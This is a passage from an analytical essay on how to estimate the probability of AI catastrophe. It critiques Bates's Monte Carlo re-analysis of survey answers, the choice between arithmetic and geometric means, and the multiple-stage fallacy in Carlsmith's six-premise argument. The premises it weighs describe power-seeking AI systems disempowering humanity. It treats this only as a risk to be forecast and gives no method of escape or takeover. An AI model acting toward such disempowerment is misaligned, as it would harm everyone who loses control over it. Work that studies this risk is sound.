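Bates's finding partly holds. Judging by the 2.3% figure, low forecasts also outnumber high ones when each person's answers are kept together. But the shuffling affects how common the low forecasts are and how far the mean falls.

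#### The same people gave 23.2% when asked directly

The survey has another gap that correlation can't explain. When Bates asked people for the overall risk directly, the geometric mean of odds was 23.2%. When he multiplied each person's own six answers and averaged the results the same way, it was 2.3%. The odds from the direct estimates are about 13 times as high, even though the same people gave both sets of answers and no one's answers were mixed with anyone else's.

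If every respondent's six answers had multiplied to that person's overall estimate, the two averages would have been identical. The mismatch between people's answers and their estimates had been hard to see because the group figures, 18.7% and 23.2%, were close. Missing answers might account for a little of the gap between the averages, but most of it must come from people whose six answers imply a much lower risk than the one they stated.

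The community's direct estimates, summarised with Bates's preferred average, give 23.2%, far above the 1.6% he presented as what the same community's beliefs imply once uncertainty is handled properly. Much of the difference was already in the respondents' answers before any simulation. The difference doesn't show whether their answers to the steps or their overall estimates were closer to the truth.

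### A few very low answers

In a forum comment on the essay, Jenner doubted that survey respondents could answer chains of conditional questions reliably, because some people tend to stay near 50% to avoid feeling overconfident, and others don't fully assume that the earlier steps have happened, even when asked to. He noted that if some people's probabilities are too low, Bates's method will also give a very low overall result.

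Shuffling answers between respondents spreads such mistakes across more forecasts. Suppose one respondent in 42 misreads three of the questions and gives very low answers to all three. If each person's answers stayed together, this would spoil one forecast in 42. After shuffling, each of the three answers appears in about one forecast in 42, so together they spoil about one in 14.

Another reader asked what would happen without the most extreme answers. The reader mentioned a group of experienced forecasters who had dropped their highest and lowest estimates of the risk of nuclear war. The reader thought there was more reason to do this here, because survey respondents may have put much less thought into their numbers.

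Bates then removed the lowest and highest 10% of the answers to each question, or about four at each end. The geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

He had trimmed both ends equally, but the result more than quadrupled, so the lowest answers must have been lowering it much more than the highest ones were raising it. Low-risk forecasts were still more common than high-risk ones, but extremely low ones had become much rarer. Bates said only the question about disempowerment still had answers spanning an order of magnitude. He called the test an important limitation that he had completely overlooked.

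Carlsmith's reviewers provide an even starker example. Take the nine who gave exact figures for all six premises, and keep each person's answers together:

| Reviewers included | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All nine | 11.2% | 1.3% |
| Without Thorstad, the lowest | 12.6% | 5.2% |
| Without Kokotajlo, the highest | 7.1% | 0.8% |

Removing Thorstad's low estimate nearly quadruples the geometric mean of odds but raises the arithmetic mean by only an eighth. The arithmetic mean is more sensitive to high estimates, and removing Kokotajlo's lowers it by more than a third. In a group this small, one person's opinion can change either average substantially. But one extremely low estimate can lower the geometric mean far more than one extremely high estimate can raise it, because multiplying six probabilities can easily give one in five million but hardly ever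 gives a result close to certainty.

The trimmed 7% isn't necessarily a better estimate than 1.6%, because a low answer can be a considered view. Thorstad, for example, had argued for his at length. Bates said he lacked the expertise to decide whether discarding such answers was reasonable. He also defended keeping a wide spread by comparing AI with cancer drugs. After a clinical trial, the best guess may be that a drug works 50% better than its competitors, while the data are still consistent with no benefit. He thought it would be radical to claim that we know nearly every step of the AI argument more precisely than that.

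His comparison supports a wide spread of possible values, but it doesn't show that the lowest survey answers describe that spread well. A trial's margin of error comes from measured results on patients, whereas the lower end of the survey comes from about four people per question, some of whom may have misread what they were meant to assume. The trimming test shows that the 1.6% depends heavily on those few answers.

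### What stays fixed when the spread grows

The Analytica group's experiment with Carlsmith's numbers held the median of each premise fixed. As the spread becomes extremely wide, the average for each premise approaches 50%, so the mean risk approaches 1/64, or 1.6%, instead of 5.1%.

Once the bell curve is wide enough, the starting values hardly matter. Even 95% is only about 2.9 above 50% on the log-odds scale, so almost half of the draws for a premise at 95% fall below 50%. The averages for Carlsmith's two premises at 40% therefore rise towards 50%, and the averages for his other four fall towards it.

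The mean risk falls slowly towards its limit. With a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, the mean risk is about 4.1%. It is about 2.8% with a standard deviation of 5, and 2.2% with a standard deviation of 10. (It is a coincidence that the limit matches Bates's 1.6%, which is a geometric mean of odds from different data.)

The limit would be 1.6% for any six premises, whether they started at 99% or at 1%, so it reflects the method more than the risk from AI. For six premises at 1%, adding spread this way would raise the mean risk from one in a trillion to one in 64. An analyst who adds spread while fixing the medians changes the average probability of each premise without any new evidence about it.

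The first drop in Bates's survey, from 18.7% to 9.7%, has a similar explanation. The geometric mean of odds is the centre of the answers on the log-odds scale, which is also where the median of a logit-normal distribution lies. The drop is therefore much like the effect of holding each question's median fixed and then adding the respondents' actual spread. Starting from the arithmetic means is like holding the means fixed, so the simulation does not lower the figure.

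If the draws are independent and each premise keeps its mean, the mean risk stays at Carlsmith's 5.1% however wide the distributions become. In the most extreme case, every draw is either 100% or 0%. Carlsmith's 95% premise is 100% in 95 rounds out of 100 and 0% in the other five, his 40% premises are 100% in 40 rounds out of 100, and so on for the rest. All six are 100% in 5.1% of the rounds, where catastrophe is certain. In the other 94.9%, at least one premise is 0%, so there is no risk. The median risk is therefore zero, while the mean is still 5.1%.

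## Which average of the simulated risks is the probability of catastrophe?

If each simulated risk represents a way the world might be, the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of those risks, which is 9.65% for Bates's survey. There is a good case for using the geometric mean of odds to combine forecasts from different people, but it gives little support to the 1.6%, which comes from applying that mean to 5,000 shuffled combinations. The method's main advocate in this debate would have applied it to each respondent's overall risk instead.

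### When each draw is a possible world

Suppose there is a 40% chance that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, and a 60% chance that she has a 45% chance. Her overall chance of winning is

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 55%

This is the law of total probability. You multiply the chance of each possibility by the chance of the event given that possibility, then add up the results. In a simulation with 5,000 equally likely draws, each draw has a weight of 1/5,000, so the sum is the ordinary average of the 5,000 risks.

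Other averages, such as the median, can describe the draws well without giving the probability of the event.

One of Bates's readers used this rule to check the 1.6%. In the online version of the essay, 7.6% of the simulated forecasts were above 35%, so even if all the others were zero, the overall risk would be at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.66%. The PDF of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* has the same problem, since the 5% of forecasts at 50% or higher alone contribute at least 2.5% to the overall risk.

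Bates treats his draws as possible worlds when he concludes that we probably live in one where the risk is below 3%. If the draws are possible worlds, the overall risk has to be 9.65%, and he can defend the 1.6% only by treating them as something else.

#### A bet that separates the two averages

Ross, the commenter from the FTX Foundation, pointed out that the Future Fund had defined its probabilities as fair betting odds. He imagined a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and you think the two are equally likely.

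The bet breaks even at a 20% chance of winning. The arithmetic mean of 1% and 49% is 25%, which makes the bet worth taking, with an expected profit of $5. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 9.0%, which would make the bet worth refusing, with an expected loss of about $11. Ross gave this probability as about 9.85%, but that figure is the odds, 0.0985 to 1.

If 1,000 people each take the bet once, half with a 1% chance of winning and half with a 49% chance, the first 500 lose about $9,500 in total and the other 500 gain about $14,500. The group gains about $5,000, or $5 each, as expected from the arithmetic mean of the two chances.

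Bates suggested in a footnote that the geometric mean might be right for a different kind of bet, one that penalises overconfident or underconfident forecasts. He later withdrew the footnote, saying he no longer knew what he had meant. The arithmetic mean also does better under the usual penalties. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happens (1 or 0), so lower is better. In Ross's example, a forecast of 25% has an expected score of 0.188, and a forecast of 9% has an expected score of 0.213.

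Bates accepted that the arithmetic mean was clearly better for examples like this. He thought the open question was whether his shuffled results were still forecasts, which might call for a geometric mean, or had become more like outcomes. He told Ross that he wasn't sure there was a principled reason to choose either average for his data.

### When each draw is somebody's forecast

Combining people's opinions is harder, because the law of total probability doesn't determine how much to trust each person. Jaime Sevilla, who has written several forum posts on the subject, recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default in September 2021. *Aggregating forecasts* cites a theoretical reason to use it from a paper by Allard and colleagues, and an empirical reason from one by Satopää and colleagues.

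Sevilla's simplest argument is that the arithmetic mean barely changes when a very low forecast becomes even lower. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10%, and an insider with private information gives it 0.1%. Their arithmetic mean is 5.05%. If the insider's information were strong enough to justify 0.01% instead, the arithmetic mean would still be about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%.

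The theoretical argument is about new evidence. Suppose two experts give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%, and then both see evidence that is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Their forecasts rise to 25% and 75%. The table shows the results of combining the forecasts before and after this update.

| | Combined forecast before the evidence | The same forecast, updated on the evidence | Experts update first, then you combine |
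| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Arithmetic mean | 30% | 56% | 50% |

With the geometric mean, it doesn't matter whether you average or update first, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. A critic replied that the order should matter if you keep weighting the experts equally, because the evidence also shows which expert to trust more. The second expert thought the event more likely, and so had more reason to expect this evidence. If you increase that expert's weight accordingly, the arithmetic mean of the updated forecasts is 56%, the same as when you average first.

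#### How well the two averages have performed

Satopää and colleagues tested several ways of combining forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. A commenter, SimonM, got a similar result with about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the arithmetic mean (lower is better).

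The improvement is real but small. SimonM found that giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more, improving the geometric mean's score from 0.130 to 0.116. Some of the advantage may depend on who was forecasting. The geometric mean of odds usually gives a more extreme answer than the arithmetic mean, which helps if the forecasters are too cautious, as Metaculus users were in the site's earlier years.

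These tests also used complete forecasts by real people about events whose outcomes were soon known. They are weak evidence about the simulated risks, which are products of six answers from six different people and are often far below 1%.

#### Objections to the geometric mean

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that when exactly one of several events must happen, the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. For example, suppose there are three events, and three experts each give 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives each event a probability of about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. You can scale the three figures up to fix this, but then your forecast for the first event depends on whether you also asked about the other two.

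Probabilities averaged with the arithmetic mean always add up correctly. The arithmetic mean is also exactly right if one of the experts has the correct model and you have no idea which one.

Commenters on that post gave one example against using the arithmetic mean and one in favor of it. In the first, nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket look like an excellent investment. In the second, the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people estimate 1 in 100 million from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up, finds it in every variant of the COVID virus, and says 1 in 10. The estimates are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the estimates can be right both times.

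Toby Ord, who co-wrote the Fermi paper that Bates took his method from, objected to using the geometric mean for decisions. In his example, you choose between a guaranteed value of 10 and a gamble worth 500 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. One expert gives the gamble a 10% chance of success and another gives it 0.1%. With the arithmetic mean, the gamble is worth about 25, so you should take it, but with the geometric mean of odds it is worth about 5.

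If the second expert's estimate drops to one in a billion, someone using the geometric mean would refuse the gamble even for a prize of 500,000. Ord found this absurd because one of the two experts still thinks there is a 10% chance of success.

Ord also gave an example where the arithmetic mean does badly. Two experts put the annual chance that an institution fails at 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean, 5.05%, gives an expected lifespan of about 20 years. The first expert's estimate gives 10 years and the second's gives 1,000, so if each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected lifespan is 505 years. Ord advised working out the consequences of each estimate before averaging.

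The expected harm from an AI catastrophe is proportional to its probability, just as the expected prize is in Ord's first example. His argument therefore favours the arithmetic mean for a funder deciding how much to spend on prevention.

A third example from Ord shows that neither average is always right. Someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each gives the third player a 50% chance of winning. Neither of them can have the king, so the third player has it and is certain to win, yet any average of the two estimates is 50%.

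#### What this means for the 1.6%

Sevilla kept the geometric mean of odds as his default, but later listed exceptions. He recommended the arithmetic mean for combining models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions. If the data include badly calibrated outliers, he advised removing them or using a method less sensitive to them, such as the median. The second exception may well apply to Bates's survey, where a few very low answers strongly affect the result.

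The argument over averages resumed in September 2023, in the discussion under Schukraft's announcement of the contest winners. One reader called the geometric mean of odds irrelevant and said the headline figure should have been 9.7%. Another objected that a single answer of 0% would reduce the geometric mean to zero, which is why Bates had replaced such answers with 1%. Sevilla replied that the arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, because if one expert in ten is certain of catastrophe, the average can't fall below 10%.

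Sevilla was more concerned that the simulation treated the answers to different questions as unrelated than he was about Bates's choice of average. He said Bates should have taken each person's total risk and pooled those totals. For the survey, that gives 23.2% using the respondents' direct estimates, or 2.3% using the product of each respondent's six answers.

To know what this group believes, we first have to decide which of its answers to trust, and we can't decide that by choosing an average.

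### Pooling first and averaging afterwards

Ross proposed a compromise that gives each average a job:

1. Use the geometric mean of odds to pool people's opinions about each premise.
2. Put a distribution around each pooled answer to show how uncertain you still are.
3. Multiply the distributions, and take the arithmetic mean of the results.
4. Use that mean as your probability when you bet or make decisions.

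He didn't apply this to the survey, but the published figures give a good idea of the result. If no uncertainty remained after pooling, the answer would be 18.7%, the product of the six geometric means. If you kept the full spread of the respondents' answers as your own uncertainty, it would be about 9.7%, the product of the six arithmetic means. Moderate remaining uncertainty should give a figure between the two.

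The compromise therefore gives a risk of between about 10% and 19%, provided you draw each premise's probability separately. That range includes the Future Fund's 15% and is entirely above the 7% threshold for its smaller prize.

The second step is the weak point, because Ross's procedure doesn't determine how wide the distributions should be, and the width alone can nearly halve the estimate. Pooling forty-two people's opinions may leave you less uncertain than any one of them, or they may all share a mistake that makes the pooled answer less reliable than it looks. But no reasonable width would bring the estimate near 1.6%.

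### Where the comparison with alien civilisations fails

Bates explained his method with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads, or none if it lands tails. The mean number of civilisations is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none, because the chance of that is 50%. Alexander concluded that the mean is meaningless here.

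The average *number* of civilisations is a poor guide to whether there are any. But the 50% chance that we are alone is also an arithmetic mean, of 0% if the coin lands heads and 100% if it lands tails.

Sandberg and colleagues average in the same way in their work on the real galaxy. N in their paper is the expected number of civilisations, and for a given N the chance that the galaxy is empty is about e^(−N). To get the overall chance, you average this over the distribution of N:

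P(alone) = ∫ e^(−N) P(N) dN

In practice they use a shortcut, the probability that N is below 1, because the two figures differ by only about 1%.

Suppose N, the expected number of other civilizations in our galaxy, is equally likely to be 0.01 or 100. Its mean is about 50, and a galaxy with an N of 50 is almost certain to contain another civilization. But the chance that we are alone is 99% in the first case and practically zero in the second, so the overall chance is about 49.5%. The mean of N gives the wrong answer because the chance of being alone falls steeply as N rises from zero, so the overall chance depends on how much of the distribution lies near zero.

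Bates's simulation has no such step. Each of his draws is already a chance of catastrophe, so their mean is the overall probability of catastrophe, even though the mean number of civilisations was the wrong answer to the Fermi question.

Bates thought the method suited AI risk partly because one outcome is so different from the others. For the Fermi paradox, that outcome is a galaxy with no other civilisations, which is at the bottom of the distribution of N. An AI catastrophe isn't at either end of Bates's distribution of risks, because it could happen in a world where the risk is 2% and not happen in a world where it is 60%.

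His other illustration has a similar problem. A shop that learns that the average person has 1.97 legs shouldn't order trousers with 1.97 legs, because they won't fit anyone. But the probability you bet on doesn't have to match any of the chances you might really have. In Ross's example you should bet as if your chance were 25%, although you know that it is really 1% or 49%.

### Does the distribution matter more than any average?

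Bates also defended his argument by telling Ross that the choice of average wasn't the important issue, and that the Future Fund should put less emphasis on single figures. He wanted people to notice the split between low-risk and high-risk worlds, and wrote that his argument would be mathematical sophistry if all he had done was find a new way to average the results.

Ross agreed that distributions matter, and said the Future Fund already used them more than its public statements suggested. This weakened Bates's case for the prize, because if the fund already used the means of its distributions as its probabilities, a reminder to do so was no reason to change its 15%.

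#### The house with faulty wiring

To explain why the split matters, Bates asked readers to imagine buying a house that has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. The sensible response is to buy expensive insurance. Then a builder mentions that an electrician called Smith did terrible work in the area. Houses that Smith wired have a 50% annual chance of fire, and other houses have a 1% chance. The buyer should now find out who wired the house, then sell it or replace the wiring if it was Smith, or save money on insurance if it wasn't.

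These figures are consistent if Smith wired about 18% of the houses. Until you find out whether yours is one of them, the chance of a fire this year is still 10%, and a fair price for insurance is still 10% of the house's value. But the possibility that Smith wired your house changes what you can learn about your risk and how you should respond. If there is a fire this year, Smith probably did the wiring, and the chance of a fire next year rises to 46%. If there isn't, it falls to 6%. If every house had the same 10% risk, it would stay at 10% either way.

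The example works because somebody has already wired the house and you can find out who it was. A commenter asked whether anything about AI plays the same role. It makes sense to be unsure of an objective chance, such as the bias of a coin, but it is much less clear that an AI catastrophe has an objective chance to discover. If it doesn't, facts about Smith or AI are evidence for updating a single probability of the event.

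Another reader answered that probabilities of probabilities can still be useful if you say what each level describes. For example, the first level could describe how hard alignment is, and the second could describe what people do about it.

#### What the survey can't show

Bates's distribution comes from disagreement between people, which may be largely unrelated to any such fact. One reader illustrated this with two imaginary respondents. The first is sure that a coin flip in 2040 will decide humanity's fate. The second thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance, and considers the two equally likely.

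Both respondents would say the risk is 50%, but only the second believes there are two kinds of world. Bates's method would treat them identically. If everyone in the survey were like the second respondent and gave the same answers, Bates's results would contain no low-risk or high-risk worlds, although every respondent believed in them. The reader suspected that most real respondents were more like the second.

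The opposite error is also possible. If one person says 5% and another says 60% because they understood the question differently, the simulation wrongly treats their answers as describing two kinds of possible world.

The split also doesn't show what people can change. Ross imagined a survey in which a quarter of experts say there is almost no chance that alignment is much harder than building a misaligned system, and the rest say it is almost certain. Experts could give these answers if the difficulty is a fixed fact about the technology that nobody can do much about. They could also give them if alignment is easy for rich, careful developers and nearly impossible for everyone else. The outcome would then depend on who builds AGI, which governments could influence.

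### When the split changes a decision

Ross described a two-step lottery to show that very different situations can have the same overall probability of disaster. You pick one of two urns at random and then draw a ball from it, and a dangerous ball means disaster. The table shows his three versions, all with a 10% risk. The last three columns show the risk after three illustrative interventions.

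| Chance of each urn and its risk | Overall risk | Halve the risk in both urns | Halve the odds in both urns | Make the worse urn 5 points less likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% chance of 9.9%, 50% chance of 10.1% | 10% | 5% | 5.3% | 9.99% |
| 50% chance of 1%, 50% chance of 19% | 10% | 5% | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| 90% chance of 0.1%, 10% chance of 99.1% | 10% | 5% | 9.9% | 5.05% |

If an intervention removes the same share of the risk in every world, whether to fund it depends only on the mean risk. The rest of the distribution matters if the intervention has little effect where disaster is nearly certain. Halving the odds of a 99.1% risk only reduces it to 98.2%, so an intervention that halves the odds achieves almost nothing in the last row. But making the bad urn less likely is far more useful there than in the other rows.

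A distribution with many low-risk worlds and a few high-risk ones can therefore make work on AI safety look either almost useless or extremely valuable, depending on which step the work can influence. Bates's survey doesn't show which step that is. Ross concluded that a high chance of low risk doesn't imply that reducing the risk is a waste of money.

#### What finding out would be worth

Bates is more convincing when he says it could be valuable to learn which world we live in. Suppose a safety programme would halve the risk in either urn, but costs as much as losing 3% of everything at stake. If the risk is 10%, the programme saves five percentage points and costs three, so it is worth doing for the net gain of two points.

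If you could find out which urn you have before deciding whether to run the programme, the information would be worthless in the first row, because you would run it either way. In the second row you would run it only if the risk was 19%, and the average gain would rise from 2 points to 3.25. In the last row the average gain would rise to about 4.7. The means are identical, so the whole value of the information comes from the split, as Bates argued.

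The information is valuable only because one of the possible answers would change your decision. If even the safer world were dangerous enough to justify the programme, learning which world you were in would have no value for this decision, however different the two worlds were.

Some evidence is also much more informative than other evidence. Sandberg and colleagues start with a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Checking 1,000 stars and finding nobody raises this only to 53%. In one of their models, observing that no civilisation has spread to our part of the galaxy raises it to 99.6%. Bates recommended research on whether humans could contain a dangerous AI, but he didn't identify a result that would distinguish his two kinds of world so clearly.

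## Does multiplying six premises build in a low answer?

Multiplying six probabilities gives the right answer if all six are right. Several critics think people rarely get them right in this format, because a long list of steps leads them to choose numbers that are too low. If so, Carlsmith's 5% was already too low before the Monte Carlo re-analyses. Some of these critics also want a model that lists what humanity has to get right instead of what has to go wrong. Such a model can produce a very high risk estimate from probabilities that look just as moderate.

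### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave each a 50% chance and multiplied them to get about 2%. Trump then passed the first four. By Silver's numbers he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this forecast to illustrate an error with three parts:

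- People don't fully assume that the earlier stages have happened. Watching Trump win four stages changes your view of him much more than imagining it does.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so some of the stages may not be necessary.
- They prefer probabilities near the middle, so a long enough list can make almost anything look unlikely.

He didn't think the second part mattered much in Silver's case. The wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that Silver's low starting estimate may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. The more likely mistake was assuming that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have only an even chance at each of the last two. Keeping Silver's 50% for each of the first four stages and using the market's 74% for the last two together gives 4.6%, which is still low but nearly three times Silver's product.

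The third part of the error is easiest to see when each step is almost certain. If a conclusion needs ten steps, and each is 99% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is about 90% likely. Someone who thinks 99% is overconfident and assigns each step 90% instead gets about 35%.

| Probability given to every step | Three steps | Six steps | Ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% |
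| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

Failing to condition on earlier steps can distort the answer even more. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. The chance that the first hundred beans you draw are blue is one in three, because if the first is blue, the rest must be too. Multiplying one-third by itself a hundred times gives practically zero.

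Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used a long list of steps to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them) works. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional, and that he had considered other routes and found them much less likely. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he added that he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the result had passed a threshold he set in advance. He still recommended the method because it makes people think through each step of a plan they might otherwise be too optimistic about.

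A reader of Yudkowsky's post thought Kaufman had underestimated how hard conditioning is. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that freezing and storage go well. If they do, cryonics may have become a large and successful industry, and most of his later probabilities should change. With about 30 probabilities, adjusting them all properly would be hard.

Kaufman asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. The six-premise argument provides a few, with mixed results. In Bates's survey, people's direct estimates were far higher than the products of their own answers. The fallacy would produce this gap, but people may also overstate the total until a list of steps makes them think it through. In September 2022, however, the superforecasters' median answers multiplied to more than their median direct estimate.

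### How shuffling a crowd's answers makes it worse

Suppose a tenth of the answers to each question are very low, perhaps because some people forgot to assume the earlier steps. If the same tenth of people gave all the very low answers, a tenth of the forecasts would be very low, however many questions there were. Randomly combining answers from different people raises that share to 27% with three questions, 47% with six and 65% with ten.

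Shuffling also separates good conditional answers from the beliefs behind them. Soares gave the six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. His later answers are high partly because he thinks a world where the early premises hold is already in deep trouble. If the simulation replaces only his answer on disempowerment with another person's 10%, the forecast falls to 7%.

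A simulation therefore can't correct for people's reluctance to give extreme answers. Any bias in the answers carries over into its result, which is also affected by splitting up each person's set of answers.

### Catastrophe as the default

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares accuses Carlsmith of this fallacy. He argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the argument's format.

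He suspected that he had done a milder version of this himself. After reaching 77% with a three-premise argument, he guessed that he would get a lower figure with six, and he got the 69% above. In his view, later probabilities should become much more extreme than most people make them. If the first few surprising stages on a list come true, some underlying force is probably behind all of them, and whoever wrote the list understood something important.

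Soares's deeper objection is to the conjunctive structure of Carlsmith's model, in which catastrophe happens only if every step occurs. In a disjunctive model, any one of several failures causes catastrophe, so survival requires every safeguard to work.

Soares thinks survival requires more than catastrophe does. In his view, somebody has to build a powerful AI system that does what they want, then use it to prevent every other AI system from destroying the world. A system that doesn't care about people has many cruder options. He expects the first team with a powerful system to have little time before another team deploys one. He also doubts that a smaller disaster would make governments act. He calls the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and he bet that it wouldn't lead to a worldwide end to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

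In his simple example of such an argument, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and AI researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% each look modest, but they multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, or a 77.5% risk of catastrophe. Soares stressed that these weren't his numbers. He wanted analysts to list the conditions for catastrophe and the conditions for survival, then reconcile the results.

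#### Lifland's win conditions

Lifland, the forecaster whose answers gave 30%, made a similar complaint in his review. He thought people should ask how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely, just as players of strategy board games often aim for "win conditions", positions from which they would feel confident of winning. For example, the major developers might agree to slow down, while safe and limited AI systems watch for dangerous ones.

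Lifland thought Carlsmith's premises lead readers to picture one AI system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would take over. Readers may then forget how many developers have to avoid building a system that would. If ten developers each have an independent 90% chance of avoiding it, the chance that all ten do is about 35%.

But the ten chances probably aren't independent. If one safety technique or one regulator protects all the developers, the chance that they all avoid disaster could stay near 90%. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing enough ways for something to happen, and slightly overstating the chance of each, can make it look almost certain.

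Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether humanity reaches a state where nobody deploys such systems. But he thought "win states" were too broad for his report, because they would require him to consider misuse, mediocre futures and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that even someone who cares only about obvious catastrophes has to work out which states are stable enough to prevent them.

#### Bensinger's objection to the conclusion

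Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started from the final estimate of a 5% risk. That means 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident to him. The world looked to him like one where catastrophe happens unless something surprising prevents it. He argued that if the true answer to a question is X, careful study shouldn't leave you 94% sure that it isn't X. He suspected that the multiple-stage fallacy had caused the error.

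Bensinger conceded that a claim with enough unlikely parts can deserve this much doubt. If an urn contains balls of seventeen colours, you should be fairly sure that the next one won't be magenta. One reply to his comment gave this point more weight, arguing that something as specific as an AI system permanently disempowering humanity usually doesn't happen, so "it happens" and "it doesn't happen" aren't equally natural starting points.

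Carlsmith answered with an imaginary forecaster, Bob, who has been wrong 99 times out of 100. Bob's next prediction may be correct, but you should still give it a low probability beforehand. A sound method can therefore assign a low probability to something that turns out to be true. Carlsmith still took the worry about overconfidence seriously and said he was open to 5% being too low or too high.

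Bob's record helps only if arguments about AI belong in a similar category, and Bensinger would deny that they do. Bensinger's objection and Carlsmith's answer both depend on what you believe before looking at the six premises, and neither shows that a particular premise has the wrong probability.

### Carlsmith's defence of the six steps

Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He acknowledged that people may not condition each premise properly on the earlier ones, that some catastrophes don't fit the premises, and that people's reluctance to give high probabilities may make extra premises lower the total. These problems don't show that another method is better. He also warned that using very few premises, or estimating the conclusion directly, can hide how many separate things have to happen.

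In an inline reply to Soares, Carlsmith gave the extreme example of being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery. Anyone estimating the probability of this should split it up, because it requires several unlikely events. He thinks the skill lies in working out how many separate parts a claim has and making any common cause a separate premise. For Silver's forecast, this would have meant asking directly whether Trump was a very effective campaigner.

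An experienced forecaster in the discussion with Bensinger also defended the method, saying that people forecasting geopolitics tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events and that listing the necessary steps tends to lower their estimates. However, the longest chain the forecaster recalled using had four steps, so this experience is limited support for using six.

#### The version with fewer premises

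The appendix to Carlsmith's report reduces the argument to three premises:

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability, given the premises above it |
| --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that are still attractive to deploy | 35% |
| Unsafe systems disempower humans on a catastrophic scale | 20% |

The product is 4.6%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%, the same as before. If he had leaned towards 50% for every step, as Soares suspected, the shorter version should have given a much higher figure than the longer one.

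But this was a weak test, because Carlsmith tried to make the versions consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in six premises. The shorter version should have come out slightly higher, because it no longer requires strong incentives to build APS systems. It came out slightly lower, probably because of rounding. A better test would give the two versions to different people and compare their totals.

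Soares thought three premises were an improvement, since answering 50% to each premise would then give 12.5% instead of 1.6%. Carlsmith didn't think the argument could get much shorter. AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and humanity has to fail to deal with it. Reasonable people can doubt each of these for different reasons.

Carlsmith accepted that he might have missed some correlation. He told Soares that he was thinking of raising his 40% for disempowerment, because a world with a trillion dollars of AI damage might be more likely to end in disempowerment than he had allowed. Raising it to 60%, for example, would bring the overall probability to 7.7%. It isn't clear how much this criticism contributed to his later estimate of more than 10%.

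#### What the premises leave out

Carlsmith doubted that his premises missed many routes to catastrophe. Almost any story in which AI systems take over includes enormous harm and disempowerment, so the last three premises would hold anyway. The most likely exceptions were worlds with weaker incentives, or ones where alignment is easy but people still get it wrong. He didn't think these made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, his total would double to about 10%. Missing routes can't by themselves explain the gap between his estimate and Soares's 77%, so most of it must come from the probabilities for the premises.

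He made a similar point about Soares's three conditions for survival. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity still had a 30% chance of survival when at least one condition fails, its total chance would be 46% instead of 22.5%.

Soares's 22.5% is therefore a lower bound on survival, just as Carlsmith's 5% is a lower bound on the risk. Someone who accepted both sets of numbers, and thought the three conditions were enough for survival, could conclude only that the risk was between 5% and 77.5%. Most of the gap between those figures is the probability of futures that neither list covers.

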